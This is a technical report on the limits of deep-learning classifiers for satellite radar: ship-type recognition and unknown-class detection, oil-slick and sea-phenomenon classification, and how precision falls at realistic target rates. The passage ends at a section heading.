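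In *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025), Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues found that researchers often train classifiers on only the three to five most common ship classes, because the rest have too few images. In OpenSARShip, a public dataset with 16 classes, three classes account for 95% of the images. A model limited to those three would mislabel the other 5%, however well it had learned. But adding classes also causes errors. For example, one network in the survey was 80.0% accurate with three classes and 56.7% accurate with six.

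### Four warning scores

A service can keep its closed-set classifier and add a score for how unfamiliar each input is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service withholds the predicted type or sends the object to an analyst. A September 2026 study compared four such scores on ships.

The simplest is one minus the highest softmax score:

$$u_{\text{soft}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

It gives the airliner a warning score of only 0.09. A small coastal freighter with class scores of 0.50 for cargo, 0.10 for tanker and 0.40 for fishing gets a warning score of 0.50. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore flag the freighter, even though its class is on the list, and miss the airliner.

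Monte Carlo dropout instead measures how much the answer wobbles. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units. If the developers leave it on in service and run the same image $T$ times, the scores differ slightly from pass to pass. The warning is the variance of these scores, averaged over the $K$ classes:

$$u_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\left(p_{k,t}-\bar{p}_k\right)^2$$

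Here $p_{k,t}$ is the score for class $k$ in pass $t$, and $\bar{p}_k$ is its mean over all passes. The hope is that different parts of the network agree on familiar images, because training made them agree, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

The other two scores ignore the softmax and work with the features, the several hundred or more numbers by which the network describes an image before it decides on a class. Call this description $f(x)$, and let $\mu_c$ be its average over all training images of class $c$. The distance to the nearest class mean is

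$$s_{\text{class}}(x) = \min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

With $\mu$ as the average over all training images of every class, the distance to the overall mean is

$$s_{\text{domain}}(x) = \lVert f(x) - \mu \rVert$$

The distance to the nearest class mean and the distance to the overall mean can disagree. Suppose there were only two features and three classes with equal numbers of images, and the class means were at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6). The overall mean would be (3, 2). An unknown object at that point would be 3.6 from the nearest class mean but zero from the overall mean, so the fourth score would give no warning. In a dataset made up mostly of cargo ships, the overall mean is close to the cargo ships, so an ordinary fishing boat may lie farther from it, and so look more unusual, than an unknown object that resembles a cargo ship.

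Researchers usually grade a warning score by its AUROC, the same measure that Vinge and colleagues report for their detector as ROC-AUC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen known one. At 100% the score separates the two groups perfectly, at 50% it does no better than chance, and below 50% unknown objects tend to get lower scores than known ones.

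### Accuracy and the share of cargo ships

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), by Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues at Italy's National Research Council, tests six pretrained models on radar images of ships. All six had been trained on large collections of images for general use. DOFA handles many kinds of sensor. Prithvi was trained on optical images, ScaleMAE on remote-sensing images at different scales, and SSL4EO on Sentinel images. SARDet100K and SARJEPA were trained on radar images, SARDet100K by detecting objects in them.

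Awais and colleagues froze each model and trained only a small classifier on its features to tell cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels apart. They repeated every test with five splits of the data and five random starting points. This is a fair comparison of the features, although a developer who retrained the whole network might do better.

The images came from two public datasets. OpenSARShip uses Sentinel-1 images, with a resolution of about 20 metres. FUSAR-Ship uses images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres. A 150-metre cargo ship therefore spans about 100 resolution cells in FUSAR-Ship and seven or eight in OpenSARShip. The ship labels in both datasets come from matching the ships with AIS data.

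| Dataset | Cargo | Tanker, as printed | Fishing, as printed | Tanker, corrected | Fishing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSAR-Ship | 1,693 | 785 | 148 | 148 | 785 |
| OpenSARShip | 5,303 | 139 | 1,825 | 1,825 | 139 |

The correction is needed because the paper almost certainly swaps the tanker and fishing counts. *Enhancing Foundation Models for Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification via Targeted Oversampling* (Awais, Reggiannini and Moroni, 2026) lists 1,825 tankers and 139 fishing vessels for OpenSARShip. The datasets' own web pages cannot confirm the swap because they don't break their totals down by ship type. Fudan University's *FUSAR-Ship Dataset version 1.0* (2020) reports more than 5,000 ship images, and OpenSAR's *Large-Scale datasets and benchmarks for deeper interpretation of SAR imagery* reports 34,528.

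The reported accuracies confirm the corrected counts for both datasets. In FUSAR-Ship, SARDet100K recognised 85.5% of cargo ships, 81.6% of tankers and 53.1% of fishing vessels. Weighted by the printed counts, these rates give an overall accuracy of 82.5%. With the columns exchanged, they give 75.6%, close to the 75.7% the paper reports. For OpenSARShip, the same calculation gives 77.8% with the printed counts and 76.05% with the corrected ones, which matches the reported figure.

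Cargo ships dominate both datasets, so Awais and colleagues rely mainly on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall $R_k$ for each class:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

A program that labels every ship "cargo" has a recall of 100% for cargo and zero for the other two classes, so its balanced accuracy is 33.3%. The top row of this table, which is a calculation from the class counts, shows how it would do when the real models train and test on the same dataset:

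| Model | FUSAR-Ship, accuracy | FUSAR-Ship, balanced | OpenSARShip, accuracy | OpenSARShip, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cargo" | 64.5% | 33.3% | 73.0% | 33.3% |
| SARDet100K | 75.7% | 73.4% | 76.1% | 53.2% |
| SARJEPA | 69.2% | 58.3% | 74.4% | 45.6% |
| SSL4EO | 68.9% | 57.5% | 73.7% | 38.2% |
| DOFA | 69.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| ScaleMAE | 66.5% | 50.9% | 73.2% | 38.7% |
| Prithvi | 66.3% | 47.2% | 73.1% | 36.0% |

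On OpenSARShip, the best model is only three points more accurate than a program that labels every ship as cargo. Its balanced accuracy of 53.2% is a real improvement over that program's, but it recognised just 29% of tankers and 37% of fishing vessels. Finer image detail seems to help, since the same model did much better on the sharper Gaofen-3 images, although the two datasets also differ in their mix of ships.

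The oversampling paper has an even clearer example. When OpenSARShip is divided into six classes, cargo ships make up 70.4% of it. ResNet-50, a widely used network pretrained on everyday photographs, had an accuracy of 70.2% and a macro-F1 (the plain average of the six classes' F1 scores) of 13.75%. A program that always answered "cargo" would score 70.4% and 13.8%, so the network had learned to do almost the same thing.

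To counter this, Awais and colleagues made artificial examples of the rare classes by interpolating between the features of real ones. The best macro-F1 rose from 34.4% to 38.6% with DOFA and from 25.9% to 32.3% with SARJEPA, but the setting that gave SARJEPA its best score also left it unable to recognise any passenger ships. Interpolation also needs real examples to start from, so it cannot help with a class that has none.

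### One satellite's ships in another satellite's images

A model that works on one satellite's images may fail on another's, even if its list of classes covers every ship. Awais and colleagues tested this by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another.

After training on OpenSARShip, Prithvi had an accuracy of 64.5% on FUSAR-Ship. That sounds like a modest loss from the 66.3% it reached when it trained on FUSAR-Ship itself. But FUSAR-Ship has 1,693 cargo ships among its 2,626 vessels, and

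$$\frac{1{,}693}{2{,}626} = 64.5\%$$

The model recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships, 0.3% of the fishing vessels and no tankers, for a balanced accuracy of 33.3%. Its overall accuracy was the cargo share of the test set. The same behaviour might give an overall accuracy of 90% in a busy container port and close to zero on a fishing ground.

The other five models did little better in this direction. None recognised even 1% of the fishing vessels, and the best result for tankers was 14%. Scale may be part of the reason, because a 30-metre fishing boat spans about 20 resolution cells in a Gaofen-3 image, as many as a 400-metre container ship in a Sentinel-1 image. Only 139 of the 7,267 ships in the training data were fishing vessels, which may also have made the models less likely to choose that label. Awais and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

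In the opposite direction, from Gaofen-3 to Sentinel-1, the models failed in more varied ways:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Cargo recognised | Tankers recognised | Fishing vessels recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA | 56.5% | 45.6% | 75% | 2% | 60% |
| Prithvi | 51.1% | 43.4% | 67% | 4% | 59% |
| SSL4EO | 29.4% | 39.7% | 10% | 86% | 23% |
| SARDet100K | 48.0% | 36.8% | 42% | 68% | 0% |
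| ScaleMAE | 54.3% | 30.7% | 65% | 27% | 0% |
| SARJEPA | 58.2% | 29.3% | 78% | 6% | 4% |

The figures for fishing vessels are uncertain because there are so few of them, and DOFA's 60% varied by about 17 points between runs. Still, a user could draw opposite conclusions from accuracy and balanced accuracy, since SARJEPA scores best on the first and worst on the second. SARDet100K clearly performed best when training and test images came from the same satellite, but it ranked fourth of six when trained on one satellite and tested on the other, in both directions.

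These tests changed the satellite, its resolution, the areas it covered and the mix of ships all at once, so they show that a type classifier can fail after such a change, but not how much of the failure comes from the sensor alone. Both radars work in the C-band, so the wavelength is unlikely to be the main cause. Viewing angle can matter too. The 2025 survey describes a test with angles from 20 to 60 degrees in which networks predicted better when their training images covered the whole range.

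A service that adds a satellite can learn very little from tests on the old satellite's images about how its classifier will perform on the new one's. It needs labelled ships from the new satellite, with enough tankers and fishing vessels to measure recall for each class. Awais and colleagues also recommend testing transfer in both directions, since the result in one direction did not predict the result in the other.

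### Held-out ships

To see whether the four warning scores can detect a class that is missing from the list, Awais and colleagues removed all cargo ships from the training data, trained the classifier on tankers and fishing vessels, and then tested it on all three. They did the same with tankers and with fishing vessels. The table gives the AUROC of each score:

| Dataset and missing class | One minus highest softmax | Dropout variance | Nearest class mean | Overall mean |
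|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSAR-Ship, cargo | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| FUSAR-Ship, tanker | 42.5% | 50.2% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| FUSAR-Ship, fishing | 42.1% | 49.0% | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8% | 49.8% | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4% | 51.5% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0% | 52.0% | 82.9% | 83.7% |

Each figure is the best result from the six models in that cell. A service would have to choose its model before knowing which class will turn up, so it should expect worse results.

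Dropout variance was close to chance everywhere, partly because of the study's design, as Awais and colleagues acknowledge. They applied dropout only in the small classifier on top, so all ten passes for an image started from the same frozen features. If an unknown ship's features resemble those of an ordinary tanker, ten slightly different classifiers will mostly agree that it is a tanker. Dropout throughout the network might do better, but the study did not test this.

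Even with the best model, the softmax score was below 50% in three of the six cases. In those cases, the classifiers tended to assign higher confidence to ships from classes they had not been trained on than to ships from known classes. A service that used low confidence as its only warning would have flagged the wrong ships.

The distance scores did best overall, with about 88% for tankers in FUSAR-Ship and 84% for fishing vessels in OpenSARShip. By the corrected class counts, these are the smallest classes in their datasets, with 148 and 139 ships, so both results rest on few examples. The same scores were no better than chance for tankers in OpenSARShip, probably because tankers and cargo ships look so alike at 20-metre resolution that distance scores cannot separate the unknown tankers from the known cargo ships.

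A classifier that is more accurate on known classes may not be better at rejecting unknown ones. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work that found the two correlated, and suggests raising closed-set accuracy as a simple way to improve rejection. Awais and colleagues argue that this correlation does not hold for ships. Their main example is weak because it compares results with different classes left out, which are different tasks. But Prithvi, the weakest model in the closed-set test on both datasets, also gave the highest AUROC in the study, which is evidence against choosing a model on accuracy alone.

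AUROC can also make a score look better than it is when unknown ships are rare. Fishing vessels make up 1.9% of the OpenSARShip images. The distance to the overall mean detected them with an AUROC of 83.7%, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all thresholds, was 23.5%. On that average, about three in four flagged images showed a cargo ship or tanker, the types the classifier was trained on.

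Distance scores are also poor at detecting when a classifier confuses one known class with another. When training and test images came from the same dataset, their AUROC for detecting misclassified ships was between 41% and 57%. A tanker labelled as a cargo ship can be very close to the cargo mean, which is probably why the classifier got it wrong.

### Tests with other kinds of unknown

All the missing classes in that study were ships. An aircraft or an iceberg might be easier to detect because it differs more from a ship, or harder because it fills only a few pixels. Two maritime studies come closer to that situation. In 2021, Ward and colleagues applied OOD methods to a vessel classifier, using synthetic overhead images to simulate encounters with rare vessels. Researchers can generate as many synthetic images of a rare ship as they need, but a method that works on them may not work on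 real images.

*Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (Warner and Patel, 2024) used optical satellite images and a classifier that separates ships from clutter. It compared two newer models with OpenMax, an established method that uses a network's internal activations to estimate the probability that an input belongs to no known class. Both newer models were better at identifying unknown images. Warner and Patel conclude that an operator can know whether to believe a classification. The ship-type results from 2026 are too uneven to support such a general claim, although ships and clutter may well be easier to tell apart than ships of different types.

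Studies of land images shed some light on why the results vary so much. Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Satellite Image Classification*, address the weakness of softmax directly. Softmax discards the overall size of the raw numbers, and they keep it as

$$\alpha_0 = \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

For the airliner with raw numbers of 0.5, −1 and 3, $\alpha_0$ is 22.1. If every raw number were ten lower, the softmax scores would stay the same but $\alpha_0$ would fall to 0.001. Gawlikowski and colleagues trained a network to produce such low raw numbers for unfamiliar images, so they had to show it some unfamiliar images during training.

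One of their tests resembles a change of sensor. The network learned land classes from the red band of Sentinel-2, with the green band as its example of unfamiliar data, and then had to recognise the blue band as unfamiliar too. The AUROC of $\alpha_0$ was 95% in regions the network had trained on and 85% in new ones. A plain two-class network trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar images got 74% and 60%. So $\alpha_0$ was a less reliable warning in new regions, where a user would probably need it most.

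TARDIS, a method by Ekim and colleagues, needs no labelled examples of the unknown. It runs unlabelled images collected during deployment through the frozen model together with known training images, then clusters the activations. If a cluster contains very few training images, TARDIS labels the deployment images in it as unfamiliar. A small classifier then learns to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In 13 of 17 tests, this classifier performed almost as well as when it was trained on true labels.

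Ten of the tests each left out one land class. The AUROC was 100% for seas and lakes, 97% for forest and 81% for rivers, but only 56% for highways. Catching 95% of the highway images would have meant also flagging 88% of the familiar ones, probably because a highway image consists mostly of fields or houses, which belong to familiar classes. An unfamiliar small boat in an image crop that is mostly water could cause the same difficulty. The method also needs unfamiliar images to form clusters, and an object that appears once in 10,000 detections may never form one.

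### What a user gets from a rejection score

A rejection score gives the user a reason to look again at some objects, but its usefulness depends on how many are flagged. In an illustrative stream of 1,000 classified objects, 20 belong to no class on the list. A threshold that catches 80% of these also flags 30% of the known ships, which is about what an AUROC of 83% allows. The user gets 310 flagged objects, of which 16 are unknown. The other four unknown objects are not flagged and keep the ship type the classifier assigned.

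A service can choose what share of known ships it is willing to flag, because it has images of known ships and can measure that share, but the share of unknown objects it catches depends on what those objects are. In the results above, that share ranges from nearly all of them to about as many as random choice would find. Awais and colleagues did not test any particular threshold. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) addresses that question for other open-set systems by estimating how reliable a finished system's decisions are, without changing its model or acceptance rule.

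A flagged image may still have the correct label. Ekim and colleagues trained a model on western Europe and detected images from eastern Europe with an AUROC of 89%, although the land classes were the same and the model may have labelled many of those images correctly. After a change of satellite, a distance score may flag nearly every ship. That would be a good reason to stop using the type labels until somebody has tested them, but it would not help an officer decide which ships labelled as tankers really are tankers.

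The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. An unflagged "tanker" may be a ship of an unknown class that resembles a tanker, or a cargo ship that the classifier has mistaken for one. A sanctions officer who needs to know the type has to get it from AIS, a sharper image or a person.

For flagged objects, the service should withhold the type but keep the detection, because the detector found something at that position even if the classifier could not name it. Using the score to filter out noise would be a mistake in a search for unusual vessels, because boats of types for which the developers collected no examples would be among the first objects removed.

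## Classifiers of oil slicks and other sea phenomena

Classifiers of sea phenomena have to tell apart patterns that look alike on radar because many unrelated causes change the water surface in similar ways.

### Why oil looks dark

Most of the echo from open water comes from ripples a few centimetres long. The echo is strongest when the reflections from one crest after another add up, which happens at a ripple length of

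$$\lambda_{\text{ripple}} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{radar}}}{2\sin\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. Sentinel-1's radar has a wavelength of 5.5 centimetres. At 23 degrees it therefore responds mainly to ripples of about 7 centimetres, and at 36 degrees to ripples of about 4.7 centimetres. Wind raises these ripples and oil damps them, which is why a slick appears dark.

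Radar can distinguish oil slicks from clean water only in moderate wind. Below about 2 or 3 metres per second, there are hardly any ripples for the oil to damp, so the clean water looks as dark as the slick. Above roughly 10 to 14 metres per second, ripples form despite a thin film of oil, and breaking waves mix the oil into the water.

Other causes of smooth water leave a similar dark patch:

| Cause | Why the water is smooth | Usual clue |
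|---|---|---|
| Mineral oil | film damps the ripples | narrow strip behind a ship or near a platform |
| Natural film from algae or plankton | film damps the ripples | swirls that follow eddies and currents |
| Low wind | nothing raises the ripples | broad patch with soft edges, often in the lee of a coast |
| Rain cell | heavy drops damp the ripples | bright patches beside the dark ones, from gusts around the rain |
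| Upwelling | cold water calms the air just above it | long patch along a coast |
| Thin new ice | ice crystals damp the ripples | freezing water |

A typical oil classifier first marks patches that are darker than the water around them. It then measures each patch's shape, contrast and edges, checks for nearby ships and platforms, and estimates how likely the patch is to be oil. Newer networks learn these clues from labelled images, but the clues are unreliable. A current can stretch a natural film into a narrow strip, and wind can spread a ship's discharge into a shapeless patch.

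### CleanSeaNet's alerts and what patrols find

EMSA's CleanSeaNet service delivered 8,206 images in 2025. It reports the position, size and confidence level of each possible spill, and the wind and swell estimated from the same image. The wind estimate helps a duty officer because a dark patch in very light wind is weak evidence of oil. It also gives an alert level, because a coastal state needs to know how much harm a spill could do as well as how likely it is to be oil.

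The state then has to find out what the patch is. According to EOmag's *CleanSeaNet*, an older account of the service, EMSA alerts the state by phone and e-mail, and final verification takes a patrol vessel or, ideally, an aircraft. The European Environment Agency's *Oil spills in Europe's seas* puts the usual delay between detection and alert at 20 minutes. It also gives the results for 2023, when CleanSeaNet detected 7,513 possible spills and states checked 2,464 of them on site:

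| Result of the check | Number | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral oil | 133 | 5% |
| Other substance | 399 | 16% |
| Unknown feature | 377 | 15% |
| Natural phenomenon | 65 | 3% |
| Nothing observed | 1,490 | 60% |

(The agency describes the checks as 41% of detections. That fits only a total of about 6,000, presumably the detections inside states' exclusive economic zones.)

The figures set only very loose limits on CleanSeaNet's precision. If every unknown feature and every "nothing observed" was a false alarm, 22% of the checked alerts were pollution of some kind. If all of these cases were real pollution, the share was 97%. For mineral oil alone, the limits are 5% and 81%.

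The checked alerts may not be typical of the rest either, because states probably send aircraft to the nearest or most convincing ones. The share of alerts checked also varies widely between countries. Lloyd's List, citing the European Court of Auditors' *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025), reports that Portugal checked 2% of its alerts in 2022 and 2023 and Greece 32%. Across all states, the auditors counted 7,731 possible spills in those two years. States checked 44% of them and confirmed pollution in "7% of cases", which could mean about 540 spills if the base is all alerts or 240 if it is only the checked ones. The auditors' total for two years is barely higher than the environment agency's for 2023 alone, so the two figures must count different things, and combining them would be misleading.

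These results describe the service as a whole, not the test performance of a neural network. EMSA began work on an AI-based tool for analysing pollution events only in 2025. Detections per million square kilometres rose by more than 58% in 2023, which the European Environment Agency attributes to sharper satellite images that reveal smaller spills. Small slicks tend to disperse sooner, so better images may well lower the share of detections that patrols confirm.

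Even a confirmed oil slick may not be an offence. EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024) points out that ships are allowed to discharge oil at concentrations below 15 parts per million outside special areas and more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Offshore platforms are also allowed to release water containing some oil, which can form a visible sheen in certain weather.

### Why a late check proves little

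A slick begins to change as soon as the oil reaches the water. Light fuels evaporate, waves break up the film, and the rest drifts at roughly 3% of the wind speed, in addition to any movement from the current. A wind of 10 metres per second moves the oil about 13 kilometres in 12 hours. An aircraft that flies to the reported position the next morning may find clean water there even if the alert was correct.

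How much a fruitless check should count against an alert depends on how likely the crew was to see a real slick. Let $p$ be the probability before the check that the alert is a real slick, and $q$ the probability that the crew would see a real slick on arrival. Assume also that a false alarm always leads to a report of "nothing observed". Then

$$P(\text{slick} \mid \text{nothing observed}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

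A record of "nothing observed" is weaker evidence against an alert when the aircraft arrives late. For an alert with an even chance of being real, if the aircraft arrives soon enough to see 90% of real slicks and finds nothing, the probability that the alert was real falls from 50% to 9%. If it arrives so late that it would see only 20% of real slicks, the probability falls only to 44%.

*EU Auditors find the Union is not doing enough to prevent pollution* also names the time between image and check as one reason for the low confirmation rate. But delay doesn't explain every unconfirmed detection. A patch of low wind leaves nothing to see once the wind picks up, so many natural look-alikes are probably recorded as "nothing observed". The 65 cases recorded as natural phenomena are therefore probably an undercount.

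Patrol reports are risky as training data because some kinds of slick, such as thin films of light fuel, vanish before anyone arrives. If a developer labelled every "nothing observed" as "not oil", the network would learn to reject these slicks. The developer could leave out the late checks if there were a record of when each crew arrived.

Even a timely flight may not identify the substance. *130 spills discovered in the North and Baltic Seas*, a February 2026 report in the German magazine Yacht, covers the 472 pollution patrols that German aircraft flew in 2025. The crews found 130 cases of pollution, one for every 11 to 12 hours in the air. They identified 36 as mineral oil and could not clearly identify the substance in the other 94. EMSA (2026) also reports that it increased its use of drones to check CleanSeaNet detections, which should shorten some of the delays.

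### One label for a whole image

General phenomenon classifiers try to name whatever pattern fills a radar image, whereas oil services search for only one phenomenon. The standard test dataset for general classifiers, TenGeoP, contains 37,553 images that Sentinel-1A took in 2016, each covering about 20 by 20 kilometres of sea. Radar specialists sorted the images into ten classes: ocean waves, wind streaks, small convective cells in the air above the sea, rain cells, biological slicks, sea ice, icebergs, low-wind areas, atmospheric fronts and oceanic fronts.

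Wang, Mouche and colleagues (2018) picked the images for *Labeled SAR imagery dataset of ten geophysical phenomena from Sentinel-1 wave mode* by hand and labelled only the prevalent phenomenon in each. An image with a rain cell over most of its area and a biological slick in one corner is therefore labelled "rain cell". If a classifier labels it "biological slick", that counts as an error, although the slick is there.

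Softmax makes this worse, because two phenomena in one image compete for the same total score. Suppose a network computes a raw number of 4 for biological slicks and 0 for each of the other nine classes. The slick's score is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 9} = 0.86$$

Now add a rain cell with a raw number of 4 as well. The evidence for the slick is unchanged, but its score drops:

$$\frac{e^4}{2e^4 + 8} = 0.47$$

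With a threshold of 0.8, the network detects the slick when it is alone but neither phenomenon when both are present. A separate yes-or-no score for each class keeps one class from lowering another's score, but training the network properly then requires images with more than one label.

Labelling each image by its prevalent pattern also misses small phenomena. A ship's discharge 5 kilometres long and 200 metres wide covers one square kilometre, or 0.25% of a TenGeoP image, so it would never determine the label.

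The ten TenGeoP classes include neither mineral oil nor internal waves, whose bands also have look-alikes. If a large oil spill filled an image, the network would have to assign it one of the ten classes, most likely "biological slick" or "low wind", the two most common look-alikes of oil. A warning score for unfamiliar inputs might catch some images of spills or internal waves, but TenGeoP cannot be used to measure how many, because its test images all come from the same ten classes.

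Later datasets address parts of the problem. *A multi‐tagged SAR ocean image dataset identifying atmospheric boundary layer structure* describes 2,100 images taken near Barbados, with twelve tags that experts can combine. AVISO, a French portal for ocean satellite data, distributes labels that use TenGeoP's classes to mark regions within an image. With region labels, a network can learn to locate rain and a slick in different parts of the same image.

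### High scores and rare phenomena

In *OceanSAR-2*, Tuel, Kerdreux and colleagues (2026) used TenGeoP to test a new general-purpose model of the same name for radar images of the ocean. The model learned from unlabelled Sentinel-1 images by producing consistent descriptions of different parts of the same image. The team compared it with three other models on about 7,500 held-out TenGeoP images. In the first test, each image received the label of the training images with the most similar features. In the second, the team fine-tuned the models to classify the images.

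| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, nearest neighbours | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanSAR-2 | 21 million | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| DINOv3 | 300 million | 91.9% | 98.5% |
| WV-Net | 24 million | 91.5% | 98.3% |
| TerraMind | 85 million | 74.9% | 87.1% |

OceanSAR-2 clearly has the most useful features before fine-tuning, and it is far smaller than DINOv3. The 98.5% accuracy is harder to interpret. It corresponds to about 110 errors in the test set, but Tuel and colleagues estimate that 1 to 2% of TenGeoP's labels are wrong, which would be 75 to 150 test images. Some of the model's errors may therefore be correct answers, and the test could hardly reveal a better model. DINOv3 reached the same accuracy although its training images were all optical, which also suggests that the task is fairly easy. Tuel and colleagues call the dataset "weakly discriminative" and want future tests to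 include oil slicks and internal waves.

The selection of images probably explains much of this. Each Sentinel-1 satellite takes about 60,000 images a month in the mode that TenGeoP uses, so the dataset holds roughly 5% of a year's output. Specialists chose those images because they were clear examples, whereas a classifier in service also receives mixed and unclear ones. The satellites observe European waters in other modes, so the 98.5% is an even weaker guide to performance in the seas that CleanSeaNet monitors.

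Rare phenomena cause problems even before anyone labels the images. In *Efficient Self-Supervised Learning for Earth Observation via Dynamic Dataset Curation*, Kerdreux, Tuel and colleagues (2025) worked with an archive of about 12 million images, most of which show ocean waves and little else. When a model is trained on such an archive, most of the computation goes to near-identical scenes.

To correct this, they thin out the common scenes during training. The model first trains on all the images for 20 rounds. Software then groups the images by features and draws a smaller, more balanced set from the groups, and the model trains on that set until the next selection. Discarding 75% of the images at each selection raised the nearest-neighbour accuracy of their largest model on TenGeoP from 80.5% to 83.6%, with the same amount of computation. Estimates of wave height and wind speed improved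 only slightly.

Kerdreux and colleagues show a real gain, but they report only overall accuracy, which can hide failures on rare classes, as it does for ship types. The method also relies on grouping the examples. An unusual pattern with too few examples to form its own group would end up at the edge of another, where the selection could easily discard it.

### Errors without an outline

Deciding whether a detector was right is harder for slicks than for ships. A ship is a single object with a definite edge, whereas a slick fades into the surrounding water and may be broken into pieces by wind. One analyst might mark three slicks where another marks one, which would change the counts of correct and false alerts.

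Area measures still depend on which analyst drew the reference outline. A common one divides the area where two outlines overlap by the total area they cover together. If one analyst draws a slick of 6 square kilometres and another draws a 4-square-kilometre core inside it, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. With a pass threshold of 0.7, either expert's outline would count as a miss when scored against the other's. It isn't reasonable to expect a network to agree with an expert more closely than a second expert does.

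Experts can also disagree about which class an image belongs to. Wind streaks can gradually turn into convective cells as the air above the sea changes, and the Barbados dataset has a tag for mixtures of the two. In TenGeoP, 1 to 2% of the labels are wrong even though specialists picked the images for their typical appearance, so experts probably disagree more often about ordinary images.

Slicks also have no equivalent of AIS, which gives at least a partial independent record of ships. Measuring recall would require finding slicks independently of the satellite, at about the time it passes overhead. Pollution patrols could do this on routes chosen in advance, but at one find every 11 or 12 flight hours, finding even 100 slicks would take more than 1,000 hours.

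## Why test scores overstate precision in service

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of targets than the sea does, because developers need many examples of the target and can leave out most of the empty water. Since precision falls with the share of targets, a model's precision can be much lower in service than in the test.

### The effect of the prior

Let $p$ be the operational prior, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags. Of $N$ images, $pN$ show a target, and the system flags $pRN$ of them. The other $(1-p)N$ show none, and the system flags $(1-p)FN$ of them by mistake. Precision is the correct share of everything flagged, so $N$ cancels:

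$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

Recall depends only on the targets and the false-positive rate only on the non-targets. As *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, changing only the ratio of targets to non-targets therefore affects precision but not recall or the false-positive rate.

The Internal Waves Service, run by the Atlantic International Research Centre in the Azores, provides real numbers. A classifier searches Sentinel-1 images of 20 by 20 kilometres for internal waves, and oceanographers check the images it flags. Pinelo, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing an operational inference pipeline for internal solitary wave detection*, tested a small network on 2,930 images with waves and 2,930 without. It flagged 2,785 of the first group and 148 of the second, so $R$ is 0.9505 and $F$ is 0.0505. With equal classes, precision is

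$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9505}{0.5 \times 0.9505 + 0.5 \times 0.0505} = 0.95$$

The team has since estimated that only about one image in twenty shows internal waves. At that prior, the same network would have a precision of

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9505}{0.05 \times 0.9505 + 0.95 \times 0.0505} = 0.50$$

The service expects about 4,000 new images a day once all the Sentinel-1 satellites are working. This is what the oceanographers would get from them, if the error rates stayed as they were in the test:

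| | Half the images show waves | One in twenty shows waves |
|---|---|---|
| Images with waves | 2,000 | 200 |
| Waves found | 1,901 | 190 |
| Waves missed | 99 | 10 |
| False alerts | 101 | 192 |
| Precision | 95% | 50% |

Pinelo and colleagues estimated about 200 errors a day for this network. Both columns have that total, but half the errors in the left column are missed waves, while 95% of those in the right column are false alerts.

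To convert a published precision to another prior, it is easiest to work with odds. A precision of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that an alert is correct. Going from equal classes to a prior of 5% divides the odds by 19, and going to 1% divides them by 99:

| Precision with equal classes | At a prior of 5% | At a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.794 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.950 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.990 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
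| 0.996 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) already recommended correcting both precision and F1 this way and plotting the results over a range of priors. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) showed that the same arithmetic rescales a whole precision-recall curve.

The formula has also held up outside Earth observation. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three sets of data connected with US economic announcements. On the two sets rich in targets, its precision averaged 0.955. On the third, where the prior was 10.5%, the formula gave 0.177 and the measured precision was 0.183. (The calculation used the recall from the third set itself, so it was not a pure forecast.)

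In practice the difficulty is measuring $F$. A classifier for rare targets needs a very low false-positive rate, and a small test cannot measure a rate that low. Suppose a model with a recall of 83% flags 2 of 500 images without targets. The 95% interval for $F$ runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. At a prior of 5%, the precision could then be from 75% to 99%.

The non-targets in the test must also resemble those in service. The negatives in the internal-wave test came from expert review, and the service sends experts only images that a classifier has flagged. These negatives were mostly images that a model had already wrongly flagged, so $F$ might be lower on ordinary sea. On the other hand, the test left out images that the experts could not decide on. In March 2026 the service had 4,640 of these, more than its 2,500 confirmed positives and roughly 1,700 confirmed negatives combined.

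An anonymous referee asked about class balance on 4 September 2026, in the open review of *Choosing an operational inference pipeline for internal solitary wave detection* (2026). Pinelo replied four days later that the paper had not tested an operational mix because the archive of checked images was too small to establish one, but he argued that the choice between the paper's two systems still stood. The formula supports him on precision, since at a prior of 5% the larger and more accurate system would reach about 0.52, hardly better than 0.50. That system is also 132 times slower.

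### The old model in service

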